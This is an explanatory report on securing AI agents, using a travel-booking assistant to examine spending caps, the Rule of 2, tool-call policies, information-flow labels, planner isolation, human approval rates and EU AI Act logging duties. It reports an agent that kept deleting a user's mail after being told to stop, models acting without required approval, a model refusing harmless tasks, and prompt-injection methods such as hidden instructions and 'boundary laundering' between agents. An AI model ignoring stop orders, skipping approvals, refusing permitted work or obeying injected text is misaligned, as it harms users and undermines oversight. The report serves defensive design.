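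The first 100 approvals save 1,200 euros, or 12 euros each. The next 300 save 900 euros, or 3 euros each. If an approval takes two minutes of someone's time at 60 euros an hour, it costs 2 euros, so the lower cap is worthwhile. If it takes five minutes, it costs 5 euros, so the higher cap is better.

More generally, an approval is worth its cost when the price of a purchase, multiplied by the error rate and the share of errors the reviewer notices, exceeds that cost. At 2 euros per approval and a 2% error rate, the threshold is 100 euros if the reviewer notices every error. If tired reviewers notice only half, it rises to 200 euros, and the lower cap no longer makes sense. At the same error rate, the expected loss on a 150-euro room is 3 euros, so paying 20 euros extra for free cancellation is not worthwhile just to guard against the assistant's mistakes.

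These averages hold only if errors are random. An attacker who has taken control of the assistant will choose amounts just below the cap, and 20 purchases of 199 euros cost 3,980 euros without any approval. The assistant could also get round the cap unintentionally, by booking two nights separately at 180 euros each. A cap on single purchases therefore needs a second cap on the total, such as the card's 900 euros for the trip. The employer can base that figure on how much it could bear to lose before somebody notices.

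## Enforcing the limits in software and measuring their cost

Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. The travel assistant is allowed to read messages from strangers, since the invitation comes from one, and to open the employee's private mail and send a reply. A prompt injection in a stranger's message can make the assistant collect private mail and send it to an attacker, even though each step is permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on how people approve agents' actions, therefore examines the combined effect of a series of authorised steps.

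### The Rule of 2

Browser security has a simple test for such combinations. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to give a piece of code no more than two of three properties: input from untrustworthy sources, high privilege, and an "unsafe" programming language such as C++, which does not prevent certain memory errors. Programmers cannot avoid every error, but an error does much less damage if the code has few privileges or if attackers cannot send it input. Chrome's security team generally rejects new features that combine all three properties. The AEPD dates the rule to 2021, but Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, traces it to 2019.

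Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to agents. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may do at most two of these things:

- process untrustworthy input;
- access sensitive systems or private data;
- change something or communicate with the outside world.

The list no longer includes the unsafe programming language. The language model has in effect replaced it, and because every agent has a model, the rule has to limit the system around it. Meta considers the rule necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

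The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for every organisation. Its example is an agent that answers e-mail automatically, receives messages that nobody has checked for attacks, has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems, and acts by itself. The AEPD says nobody should allow an agent to combine these last three properties, though any two are permitted.

| Permitted pair | The AEPD's condition | What the e-mail agent could still do |
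|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | No action takes effect without human supervision | Draft replies for a person to send |
| Sensitive data and automatic action | The information's integrity and security are guaranteed | Answer verified senders only |
| Untrusted input and automatic action | The agent cannot reach sensitive or personal data | Run in a test mailbox with invented messages |

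The AEPD counts changing the agent's own long-term memory or copying sensitive information to another of the organisation's stores as an "action", as well as sending a reply. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and saves notes about it can therefore break the rule without sending anything.

### The travel assistant under the rule

The travel assistant fails the test because it reads text from the organiser and from hotel websites, can see the mailbox and the calendar, and makes bookings and sends replies. Spending caps do not solve this, because buying even a cheap bus ticket without approval is still an automatic action by an agent that has read strangers' text and private mail.

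Meta's version is a little more flexible because it lets such an agent write to trusted recipients without review. But the organiser hardly counts as trusted, because they are the stranger whose message the assistant has just read. A fixed reply where the assistant can fill in only an arrival time would carry little risk, though on a strict reading of the AEPD's version, a person would still have to supervise it.

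One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details. A person confirms every reservation and deposit. The agent may open only web addresses that a trusted source has returned, never one it has put together itself. Without that restriction, an attacker could make the agent leak data by including it in a web address that the agent opens.

The employer could also split the trip into two sessions:

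1. One session searches hotel websites. It knows the city, the dates and the number of guests, but has no access to the mailbox, the calendar or the employee's name.
2. Ordinary software copies the hotel's name, the price and the cancellation terms into fixed fields and discards all other text.
3. A new session, which has the employee's details, receives only these fields and makes the booking.

Both sessions can act, but the searching session takes untrusted input without holding sensitive data, and the booking session holds sensitive data without receiving free text from strangers. Meta also allows a session to switch from one pair of these properties to another, but not back. For example, an agent may search the web and then open internal systems if it loses its ability to communicate at that point. It must not regain that ability, because the web pages are still in its working text.

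The Rule of 2 covers little besides security. The AEPD points out that the rule does not address whether the data are complete, current and free of bias, whether the agent and outside recipients get only what they need, or whether stricter conditions apply because the data concern health or children. A recruitment agent that waits for approval before rejecting anyone satisfies the rule even if it ranks older applicants lower. Meta adds that the rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may confirm a harmful action without reading it.

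### Why a check outside the model is stronger

Instructing a model to "never send private mail to outsiders" makes the right behaviour more likely, but nobody can say how much more likely when the next attack is worded differently. A separate program can check each proposed tool call against a rule. It gives the same answer for the same call, whatever led the model to propose it, because it doesn't treat the attacker's text as instructions.

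Most experiments on such checks use *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated office with 70 tools and 97 ordinary tasks in four groups: workspace, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. Researchers plant hostile instructions in the e-mails, files and web pages that the agent reads, then count how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used AgentDojo to test FIDES, a Microsoft design that hides untrusted text from the model where possible. Without a final check on tool calls, 21 attacks still succeeded, but none did once the check was added. Software that tries to recognise attacks is no substitute. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tried three detectors on AgentDojo and found they missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

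The check has to cover every route to the outside. Shi and colleagues offer their software in two forms, one built into the agent by developers and one placed between the agent and its tools. The second is easier to install, but it does not intercept calls to tools that are part of the agent.

### Narrow credentials that expire

The employer can start with the credentials. For one trip, the process could look like this:

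1. The employee starts the task, and the employer's identity service issues an access token for it.
2. The token covers free and busy hours from 10 to 14 May and messages from the organiser's address, and nothing else.
3. The calendar and the mail system check the token before they answer each request.
4. The token expires after two days, or earlier if the employee closes the task.

An attacker who takes control of the assistant gets only this access, and only for two days. But a token usually lets the assistant into a service without controlling what it does there. A token for a booking service, for example, may work for any hotel at any price. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which specific actions somebody has authorised.

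### Lists of allowed tools and parameters

A list of allowed calls closes that gap, because it covers the details of each call as well as the name of the tool. The AEPD recommends such lists along with rigid formats for the parameters. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, handles each tool call in four steps:

1. It collects the rules for the tool in question.
2. It applies the prohibitions first.
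3. It then looks for a rule that allows the call with exactly these parameters.
4. If it finds none, it blocks the call and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

Suppose the employer's rule is: "The assistant may book one room at Hotel A or Hotel B, from 11 to 13 May, with free cancellation, for at most 640 euros in total." Progent writes its conditions in JSON Schema, a common format for describing what a piece of data must look like. A simplified policy in that style could be:

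```json
{
  "tool": "book_room",
  "effect": "allow",
  "conditions": {
    "required": ["hotel", "arrival", "departure",
                 "rooms", "free_cancellation", "total_eur"],
    "properties": {
      "hotel":             { "enum": ["Hotel A", "Hotel B"] },
      "arrival":           { "const": "2027-05-11" },
      "departure":         { "const": "2027-05-13" },
      "rooms":             { "const": 1 },
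      "free_cancellation": { "const": true },
      "total_eur":         { "type": "number", "maximum": 640 }
    }
  }
}
```

The "required" line is easy to forget. Without it, a call that leaves out the price would pass, because JSON Schema checks a field only if it is present.

The policy still has two gaps. It checks each call separately, so the assistant could make the same valid booking twice. The model also fills in the price, and could write 600 when the hotel charges 700. The booking program has to compare that price with the hotel's offer, and the card needs its own spending limit for the trip.

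To spare people from writing such rules by hand for every task, Progent has a language model draft the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model proposes changes as the agent gathers information. For instance, once the assistant has found the organiser's address, the policy can restrict outgoing mail to that address. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, then checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. An attacker who manipulates the drafting model therefore still cannot widen the agent's powers without approval. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo experiments needed approval.

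*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policy rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that makes the agent tell its user something false.

### Isolation from other systems

A sandbox is a closed environment from which an agent can reach only certain folders and network addresses. If an attacker persuades the agent to delete files, it can delete only those inside the sandbox. The AEPD recommends sandboxes for agents in daily use as well as in development. It also recommends hard limits on the number of steps, which stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

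A sandbox with a fixed list has trouble with actions whose safety depends on what came before. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares a confidential design with published research. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but it leaks the design if the address contains part of it. A lax sandbox allows that request, while a strict one blocks the website or the design, both of which the agent needs for its work.

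### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control deals with this problem by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as the agent uses the data. One label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and another lists who may read them.

When the agent combines several items, the result gets the strictest labels of any of them. If one item is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every item may read it. Suppose the employee and the organiser may read the invitation, while the employee and a doctor may read a medical letter. A note based on both has only one permitted reader:

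{employee, organiser} ∩ {employee, doctor} = {employee}

Before each tool call, a program outside the model applies two tests:

- **Trusted action.** The assistant may take a consequential step, such as a payment, only if trusted information alone led to the decision.
- **Permitted flow.** It may send data only to people on the data's list of readers.

The assistant can therefore send the organiser an arrival time but not the combined note. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an outgoing message if it meets either test. The employee can then deliberately send a document to somebody new, but a stranger's text cannot make the assistant send it.

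Labels spread, which is a serious practical drawback. Once the assistant has read the invitation, a stranger's text influences all its later decisions, so it is no longer allowed to pay for anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every item carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. It recommends using labels in addition to keeping access narrow, which also leaves fewer items to label.

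### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The main remedy is to divide the work between two models. CaMeL, a design from 2025, works as follows, according to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program, for example: find the organiser's message, extract the dates, search for rooms, book the cheapest one within the limit.
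2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the message and supplies the dates.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

A hidden instruction in the invitation can still produce the wrong dates, but it cannot add a step that sends mail to a stranger, because the program was complete before any model read the invitation. Fixing the program in advance also makes the assistant less flexible. If the organiser asks the employee to choose between two hotels, the assistant can respond only if the planning model included a step for that question.

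FIDES is somewhat less rigid. Its planner can query the isolated model and accept only "yes" or "no", or a choice from a short list. An attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one such answer. The planner can also read the untrusted text directly, but then it can no longer take steps that require trusted information.

Neither design guarantees that the content is correct. An attacker could make the isolated model write a false summary, which the planner would pass on. Data can also leak through the agent's choices. If the assistant asks for a step-free room only when it has found a medical letter, the hotel learns something about the letter even though none of its text leaves the mailbox. Costa and colleagues do not try to stop such leaks, because the necessary rules would block too much ordinary work.

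### Safe agents that are unsafe together

The problem of combinations also arises when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. A hostile instruction in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator then included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

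The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove that in any system where at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass on what they find, some request will let that data change another agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits requests between agents into an instruction field and a data field. The instruction field may contain nothing that came from a tool. The receiving agent can use the contents of the data field, but its planner cannot read them. An employer whose travel assistant hands receipts to an expenses agent could adopt the same separation, although a hotel's agent would have to support it too.

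### What the experiments found

These designs reduced successful attacks to almost nothing. They differ much more in how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.

| Design and test | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 84% without protection, 50% with it | 152 without, 0 with |
| Progent, AgentDojo | About the same with and without | 39.9% without, 1.0% with |
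| Progent, ASB (ten other kinds of agent) | About the same with and without | 70.3% without, 3.9% with |
| CaMeL on each agent separately, average of five models | 21.6 percentage points fewer with protection | 12.9% without, 0.2% with |
| Multi-CaMeL, same five models | 24.8 points fewer with protection | 12.9% without, 0.0% with |
| Flowsh, command-line and office tasks | 7.9 to 9.7 points fewer than in a lax sandbox | 0% with |

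The FIDES figures for completed tasks are simple averages across AgentDojo's four groups. For both versions of CaMeL, the figures for completed tasks come from 112 professional tasks in the AssetOpsBench test set, and the attack figures come from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

**FIDES** reduced task completion much less than adding the same checks to an ordinary agent, which then completed only 42% of the tasks. The largest losses were in banking, where an ordinary agent without checks completed 98.8% of the tasks, while FIDES completed 65.0% with its checks off and 52.5% with them on. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the software can't distinguish from an attack.

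On the travel tasks, by contrast, an ordinary agent completed 70% without checks and 73% with them, so the checks did not lower its completion rate. They let most travel tools run on untrusted information as long as no private data went to the wrong reader, and none did in these tasks. FIDES completed only 41%, because its model, GPT-4o, had trouble working with text it could not see. With the stronger model o1, it completed 68%. An employer with a simple travel assistant might therefore do better with checks alone than with the full FIDES design.

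That conclusion depends on what counts as an attack. With the checks on, AgentDojo recorded 11 successful attacks on the ordinary agent in the travel group, but Costa and colleagues judged on review that none were real. Among others, they excluded attacks that only alter the text the agent produces. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, arguing that a person could not detect the manipulation either. Someone paying for a hotel room may well care about being steered this way, and the figures provide little evidence about protection against biased recommendations.

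**Progent** seems to protect agents with almost no drawback, but its guarantee is weaker. It lets the planner read untrusted text and restricts only the calls that follow, so an attacker can still influence any choice the rules allow. Its results are also from GPT-4o. The researchers assumed a careless user who approves every request to widen the policy. When a person reviewed the policies properly, no attack succeeded. The first policy, which the model drafted from the user's request alone, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

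**CaMeL** lost fewer points with stronger models. The loss averaged 21.6 points per agent, but 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lost another 0.85 points with these two. The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive which data, so a complete installation could lose more.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against concluding that good models no longer need it. The attacks in the test set are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones, and in large-scale tests such attackers have succeeded against every leading model. Caution can also make a model less useful: Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because the test set looked like an attack.

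A few AgentDojo tasks are also faulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has replaced the bill's text, so no agent could complete the task, however well protected. This problem doesn't affect completion rates from runs without attacks, such as those in the table.

Protection also takes time and computing power. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that tracking data in this way slows agents considerably, which matters when someone is waiting for an answer.

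### Where limits made agents more useful

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair to protected agents. The comparisons count every task an unprotected agent completes, even though a careful organisation would make it ask before each payment or deletion, but they count only the tasks a protected agent completes without asking. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting approvals as well, and reporting how many tasks an agent completes with no approvals, one, two and so on.

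Limits can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, simple label checks reduced it by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks, because the software could show that many actions were safe. The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the rules and designed to avoid breaking them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approval, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

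Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a source instead of approving each action. If a trusted colleague sends a list of ten jobs, one confirmation replaces ten. For the trip, the employee could confirm that the invitation is genuine and let the assistant book the train and the room and update the calendar. But the invitation could contain text the employee can't see, such as white text on a white background, so the software should show the employee exactly the text that the model will read.

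Flowsh applies labels to an agent that types commands into a computer, even though nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and websites the command uses, and holds back changes to files until the check is complete. It blocks forbidden network requests before they leave, because they can't be recalled afterwards. Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a lax sandbox that had to ask for approval for every action it could not guarantee was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task in office work and 22.5 times fewer in command-line work.

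Whether that is worth the lost tasks depends on what an approval costs. Suppose, to take invented starting figures, that the lax sandbox completes 80 of 100 office tasks, and that Flowsh needs one approval for each task it completes. The measured differences then give:

| | Tasks completed | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 80 | 464 |
| Flowsh | about 72 | about 72 |

Flowsh saves 392 approvals, worth 784 euros at 2 euros each, but leaves eight more tasks undone. It is cheaper if a person can finish each of those eight tasks for less than 98 euros. That will usually be true of booking a hotel, but perhaps not of repairing a server at night.

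Some of the loss looks avoidable. *Sightline* (2026) tested a way to remove labels from data that had not really influenced a result. With one small model on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and kept almost all the labels that mattered for stopping attacks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured the effect of better arrangements of agents and tools, and found that they can recover only part of the lost usefulness. To recover more, an organisation has to decide when a label may be lifted. Kolluri and colleagues do not let Prudentia ask for a general release of private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation. They leave that decision to a person, one tool call at a time.

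## Supervising the agent in use

Software checks can keep the travel assistant from overspending or writing to a stranger, but they don't show whether it chose a sensible hotel, and they leave some decisions to a person. The employer therefore has to supervise the assistant while it works. The AEPD advises organisations to assume that complex systems will fail at some point and to prepare for it. A supervisor needs:

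- tests that the agent must pass before release and after every change;
- a log of what it read, sent and did;
- approval points, where it waits for a person;
- a way to stop it;
- a way to reverse its actions.

### Testing before release

The AEPD recommends "golden testing", which compares an agent's result with a fixed reference result already judged correct. For the travel assistant, the employer could set up a test calendar, a copy of a booking site and a test mailbox containing an invented invitation. The reference result might be a room booked at Hotel A from 11 to 13 May for at most 640 euros, and one reply to the organiser.

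Because an agent's steps vary between runs, the test should check the outcome and look for forbidden tool calls, without requiring an exact sequence of steps. It also has to run many times. If the agent passes all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 runs without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

Some tests should check whether the assistant asks for approval when required. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which models acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases. In the earlier example with 400 approvals a year, that rate would mean one or two unapproved purchases a year, unless the software blocks them. The paper also reports that three of its test templates omitted message text the model needed, so a failed result may be due to a flaw in the test.

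The AEPD wants organisations to decide when each update takes effect, test it in isolation first and be able to return to the previous version. It also suggests introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so organisations need to retest their safeguards when they change models.

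### Stopping the agent and reversing its actions

Users cannot rely on an agent to stop when told. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A working stop button has to act outside the model, by ending the program and revoking its access tokens.

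Some stops should be automatic. The AEPD recommends "circuit breakers", which interrupt an agent when software detects an endless loop, mass access to data or an attempt to send out large amounts of information. A hard limit on steps is simpler. If booking a trip usually takes about twenty steps, the employer could stop the assistant after forty and have someone look at what went wrong.

An escalation path determines who takes over. The AEPD suggests alerts for events such as repeated failed tool calls or access to health data that the task does not need. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a rule for the company's coding agent. An automated check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent can try a safer action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running without a user interface, the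 program ends instead.

Stopping the agent halfway can leave the employee with a train ticket and no hotel room. The software should show which actions are complete, so somebody can finish or cancel the rest. The AEPD tells organisations to assess whether they need a way to reverse an agent's actions, for example when the agent can modify personal data. The employer can keep earlier versions of calendar entries and hold deleted mail in a recoverable folder for a few weeks. These copies are personal data too, so they need a deletion date.

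### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires several of these measures for high-risk systems, which include an agent that screens job applicants but not an ordinary travel assistant.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use. They do not have to include a copy of everything the systems read.

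Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The AEPD suggests considering two-person approval for other automated processes that greatly affect people's rights.

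Article 26 covers the deployer. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that uses a recruitment agent to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the agent, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise;
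- tell applicants about the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

Providers, too, must keep the logs they control, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Naming a department as overseer is not enough evidence of compliance. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises employers to record the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

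None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, a date that many older guides still give. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. It is separate from the data-protection proposals that would change Article 22 of the GDPR, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets these dates:

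| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| System already in use when the duties start | After a significant change in its design |
| System already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendments left the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged, but detailed technical standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives a presumption of compliance, and it concerns quality management. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers must also monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring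 plan.

An employer could avoid the duties for a while by introducing its recruitment agent before December 2027. But agents change often, and a new model or tool might count as a significant change in design. Nannini and colleagues concluded in April that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Fixed reference tests and a record of every version would help an employer notice and explain such drift.

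### How much to record

A full log can prove what the assistant did, but it also records a great deal about its user and the people it wrote to. If the assistant opens the organiser's message about a recent operation, the log will include that information. Over a year, the log may also reveal when each employee works, whom they write to and how often they see a doctor.

The AEPD recommends keeping extensive records of the data an agent processed, the sources it accessed and the services it used. It also wants logs to hold only essential information, under pseudonyms and with expiry dates. To meet both aims, it proposes keeping one log for each purpose and stopping shared components, such as the language model, from storing content of their own. This avoids much duplication, since a component that logs each request could store the same e-mail twenty times during one booking.

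The employer still has to decide what the remaining log contains. The periods below are suggestions, since the GDPR sets no fixed number of days. It allows storage only for as long as the purpose requires.

| Kind of log | What it can prove | What it exposes | Suggested retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | What the assistant read, sent and did, and often why | Everything in the messages it opened | 30 days |
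| Metadata only | Time, tool, recipient, amount and who approved | Contacts and habits, but no message text | Six months |
| Sealed content | The same as full content, once somebody opens it | Little to daily staff, everything to those who open it | Six months, then destroy the keys |

Full content is most useful during a trial period, when staff need to find faults quickly. But thirty days is too short for many disputes. If the assistant books the wrong room in January for an event in May, the employee may not find out until May.

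Metadata can cover that period less intrusively. An entry such as "02:14, e-mail sent, outside address, three attachments, no approval" is enough to raise an alarm, but it does not show which invoices went out or which hidden instruction caused the assistant to send them. Metadata can also be sensitive. A message to a cancer clinic suggests an illness even if its text is not recorded. Replacing a name with "employee 417" reduces the exposure, but someone with the key can still identify the employee.

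A sealed log keeps the evidence without letting supervisors browse it. It could work like this:

1. Software outside the assistant encrypts each entry as it writes it, with a separate key for each task.
2. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later deletion or alteration is detectable.
3. Two people, such as the data-protection officer and the head of security, each hold part of what is needed to unlock the keys.
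4. After an incident, they open only the tasks concerned and record their reason.
5. After six months, the software destroys the keys, except for tasks under investigation.

A slow decline in quality will go unnoticed if nobody reads the log, so the travel assistant's log needs metadata that people can read while the content stays sealed. A recruiter who oversees applicant screening needs to see more than metadata before each decision, including the application, the agent's ranking and its reasons. The recruitment system can show these without giving the recruiter access to every logged message.

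Sealed logs are still personal data, and people can ask what they contain. The employer should also forbid managers to use the logs for performance reviews. The AEPD says traceability can legitimately be used to check on employees to prevent abuse, but warns that logs can become profiles of staff.

### How often people catch errors

An approval point protects the employer only if the person examines the request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This rate alone is not proof of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

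Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The difference is very large, although the company published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

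The result also affects the spending cap calculated earlier. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of errors, an approval would be worth its cost only for purchases above about 735 euros, instead of 100.

People did better in a study where they had more information and more reason for suspicion. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers made a total of 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one example, a user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained raw invoice data. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the next action, and 32.5% when they saw the original instructions and a full log. They approved 24.2% when the screen also stated the combined effect of the agent's steps and linked it to the evidence, though the difference between the last two figures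 could be due to chance.

Yan tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day with an inbox and an airport trip. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action let 40.3% of these seven through, and took about eight seconds per decision. Some may have approved an action because they didn't object to it. Thirty of 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, participants let 32% through.

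Frequent requests for approval also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not explain what would happen to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may reflect habit, so an employer should not treat it as a reason to give the agent more freedom.

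### A day's requests

Suppose a department's assistants send a supervisor 200 requests a day, four of which are unsafe. The first three rows below use the approval rates and median times from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. With short descriptions, for example, 200 decisions at 16.3 seconds each take 54 minutes.

The last row adds an automated filter that decides which requests to send to a person. Its error rates come from the fast first stage of Anthropic's check, which flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that really went too far. At those rates, the filter would send a person about 17 harmless requests and nearly all of the unsafe ones.

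| Method | Requests seen | Time a day | Unsafe actions that go ahead | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 200 | 54 minutes | 2.2 | 16 |
| Instructions and full log | 200 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 1.3 | 25 |
| Linked evidence | 200 | 1 hour 51 minutes | 1.0 | 28 |
| Filter, then linked evidence | about 20 | 11 minutes | 1.2 | 2 |

The filter cuts the supervisor's work to about a tenth and lets through only slightly more unsafe actions than a person who examines everything with linked evidence. It also greatly reduces mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

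These figures are rough. The filter's miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, all from coding work. Median times leave out the effect of a few very long decisions, and the calculation ignores the disruption to other work. Participants in the study knew to expect trouble, whereas a supervisor who sees four unsafe requests in 200 may stop looking for them. If supervisors performed like Anthropic's testers, catching about 17% of the unsafe requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, 3.7 of the four unsafe actions would go ahead.

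### Fewer, better-chosen requests

The usual response to such results is to recommend showing people fewer, more carefully chosen requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending only some, because each request uses up attention that a more dangerous one may need. This finding comes from a calculation rather than an experiment with people.

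Usage data suggest that the kind of request matters too. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, but they still show that people read plans more critically. The travel assistant could therefore present the trains, the hotel, the total price and the cancellation terms together, and ask once before paying. The software would then have to block anything outside the approved plan.

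An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* decides which of the agent's actions to review based on who is affected. He relies on the automated check when the agent works on his own code but reviews its actions himself when they concern other teams. An employee could likewise let the assistant update a private calendar but check any message to a client.

Reducing the number of requests is not enough. When an automated reviewer in Yan's experiment sent participants only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went too far, they still approved 46.1% of those seven. Another group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests on average, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the difficult decisions. The groups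 saw different requests, so the comparison does not prove that setting rules made people less careful. An employer should still use "forbid" for actions it never wants, rather than rely on a tired employee to reject them.

A better request quotes the user's original limit, names the exact recipient and amount, and explains the result of the earlier steps. For example, it could read, "This reply contains details from a medical letter. You asked the assistant to send only your arrival time." *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can recover from the action, so that a non-refundable booking stands out.

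The software that produces that explanation can miss violations. In a separate test, the monitoring program in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a supervisor would get no warning about the rest. Participants also had trouble with violations that depended on several earlier steps, approving 7 of 30 whether they saw the full log or the linked evidence.

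For the most serious decisions, the employer can add a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently missed 24% of unsafe requests, both would miss about 6%. In practice the improvement is likely to be smaller, because both see the same screen and the second may trust the first. Two-person approval also doubles the review work, so it makes more sense for rejecting a job applicant than for booking a hotel room.

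According to the AEPD, reviewers need authority, information, time and freedom from pressure to agree with the agent. The agency also calls for regular audits of whether human supervision works. An employer can do this by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that reviewers should refuse, with the action disabled. If reviewers keep approving these tests, the employer should reduce their workload, improve the requests or take the decision away from the agent.

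## Choosing between existing law, new statutes, standards and platform rules

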